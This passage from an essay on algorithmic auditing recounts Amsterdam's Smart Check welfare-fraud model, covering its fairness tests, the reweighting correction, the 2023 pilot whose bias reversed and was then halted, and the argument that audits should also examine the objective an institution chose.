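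In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first check. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find more real problems among them, without bias against vulnerable groups. The city estimated that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Officials had reason to be careful about bias, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

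Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality, age and details that could reveal ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that shows how each piece of information affects the score. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, says an investigator would check every flag and another official would make the final decision on the benefit.

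The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The labels also depended on the investigators' judgement, so the model could have learned any prejudices they had.

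The city consulted Deloitte and data protection bodies, which approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the project.

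Whether the first version was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure, as Lighthouse Reports' figures show.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

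The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

The city decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. This is easy to explain to the public, but it does not give people who filled in their forms correctly the same protection in each group. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone in each of the two invented groups above, a sound application would have a 20% chance of being flagged in group 1 and a 12.5% chance in group 2.

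The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers the same way and found the opposite bias. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

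To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the association in the training data between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation. After retraining, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

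The correction worsened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and after the correction they fared even worse by comparison. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

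When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can fully satisfy every definition of fairness, but a bad model can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Amsterdam would have had to measure bias by the other definitions to find out whether its model could improve on several.

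In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Algorithm Register dates this pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

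Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the score needed for a flag could have reduced the number of flags, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, the women's rate would have been 22% higher. But the 95% interval for the gap would have run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, which includes zero.

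Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

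He was probably right to stop. Even without the bias, the pilot had given no reason to put more people through investigations. But the decision returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that the city had avoided this problem instead of solving it. The city promised a report on bias among its staff and has postponed it several times. An audit of a new system should include the arrangement it would replace, because abandoning the new system leaves any unfairness in the old arrangement in place.

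The public register does not yet reflect the pilot's results. The entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use. But the listed advantages still include treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process and identifying cases better than staff, and both claims are based on tests done before the pilot.

The city did give outsiders unusual access, which Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust officials to run the tests honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, this method revealed the problem with parents, and other public bodies could copy it.

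### Auditing the objective

Smart Check's designers tested thoroughly for bias, but the Participation Council had objected to the city screening every applicant for signs of wrongdoing at all, and no bias test could settle that objection. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its objective may only certify an unequal policy. Their example is the health-care model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that if it is wrong to put poor families under mass surveillance to detect fraud, flagging them at the same rate across racial groups does not make it right.

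At the care agency, an auditor might confirm that the scheduler achieves the highest average welfare, as its objective requires, and treats men and women alike. She would then approve P without mentioning the villages.

There is good reason not to let the auditor choose the objective. Nobody elected her, and she has no better claim than the agency to decide whether the average matters more than the worst-off. An audit that depended on her moral views would also be hard to predict or challenge. But she can still report who chose the objective and what people lose because of it. The agency's planners had three policies to choose from, so she can publish what each group would get under all of them. For a trained model, she can ask the developer to train versions with other targets and compare whom they select, as the researchers who studied the health-care model did.

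Ragnedda and Ruiu also want auditors to record which alternatives an institution considered and what would happen without automation. Public bodies should write contracts that give them access to documents and independent tests, and that let them abandon a system without losing essential data. Auditors should check whether a person who objects to a decision can reach an official with the power to correct it, a power that Australia's home-care assessors had lost. All this could be part of existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without a new regulator.

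The people affected should have a say in the objective before anyone deploys the system. The European Union's AI Act encourages organisations to involve them "where appropriate" when assessing risks to fundamental rights, but does not always require it. Amsterdam involved them, then went ahead against their advice. An auditor could have required the city to answer the council's objection in writing before it paid for further tests. A regulator or funder would probably have to give her that power, because an operator that hires its own auditor can leave the objective out of her contract.

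Sometimes the best response is to build a different system or none. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to look for people entitled to welfare who have never applied. That model would make mistakes too, but a person it wrongly picked out might receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
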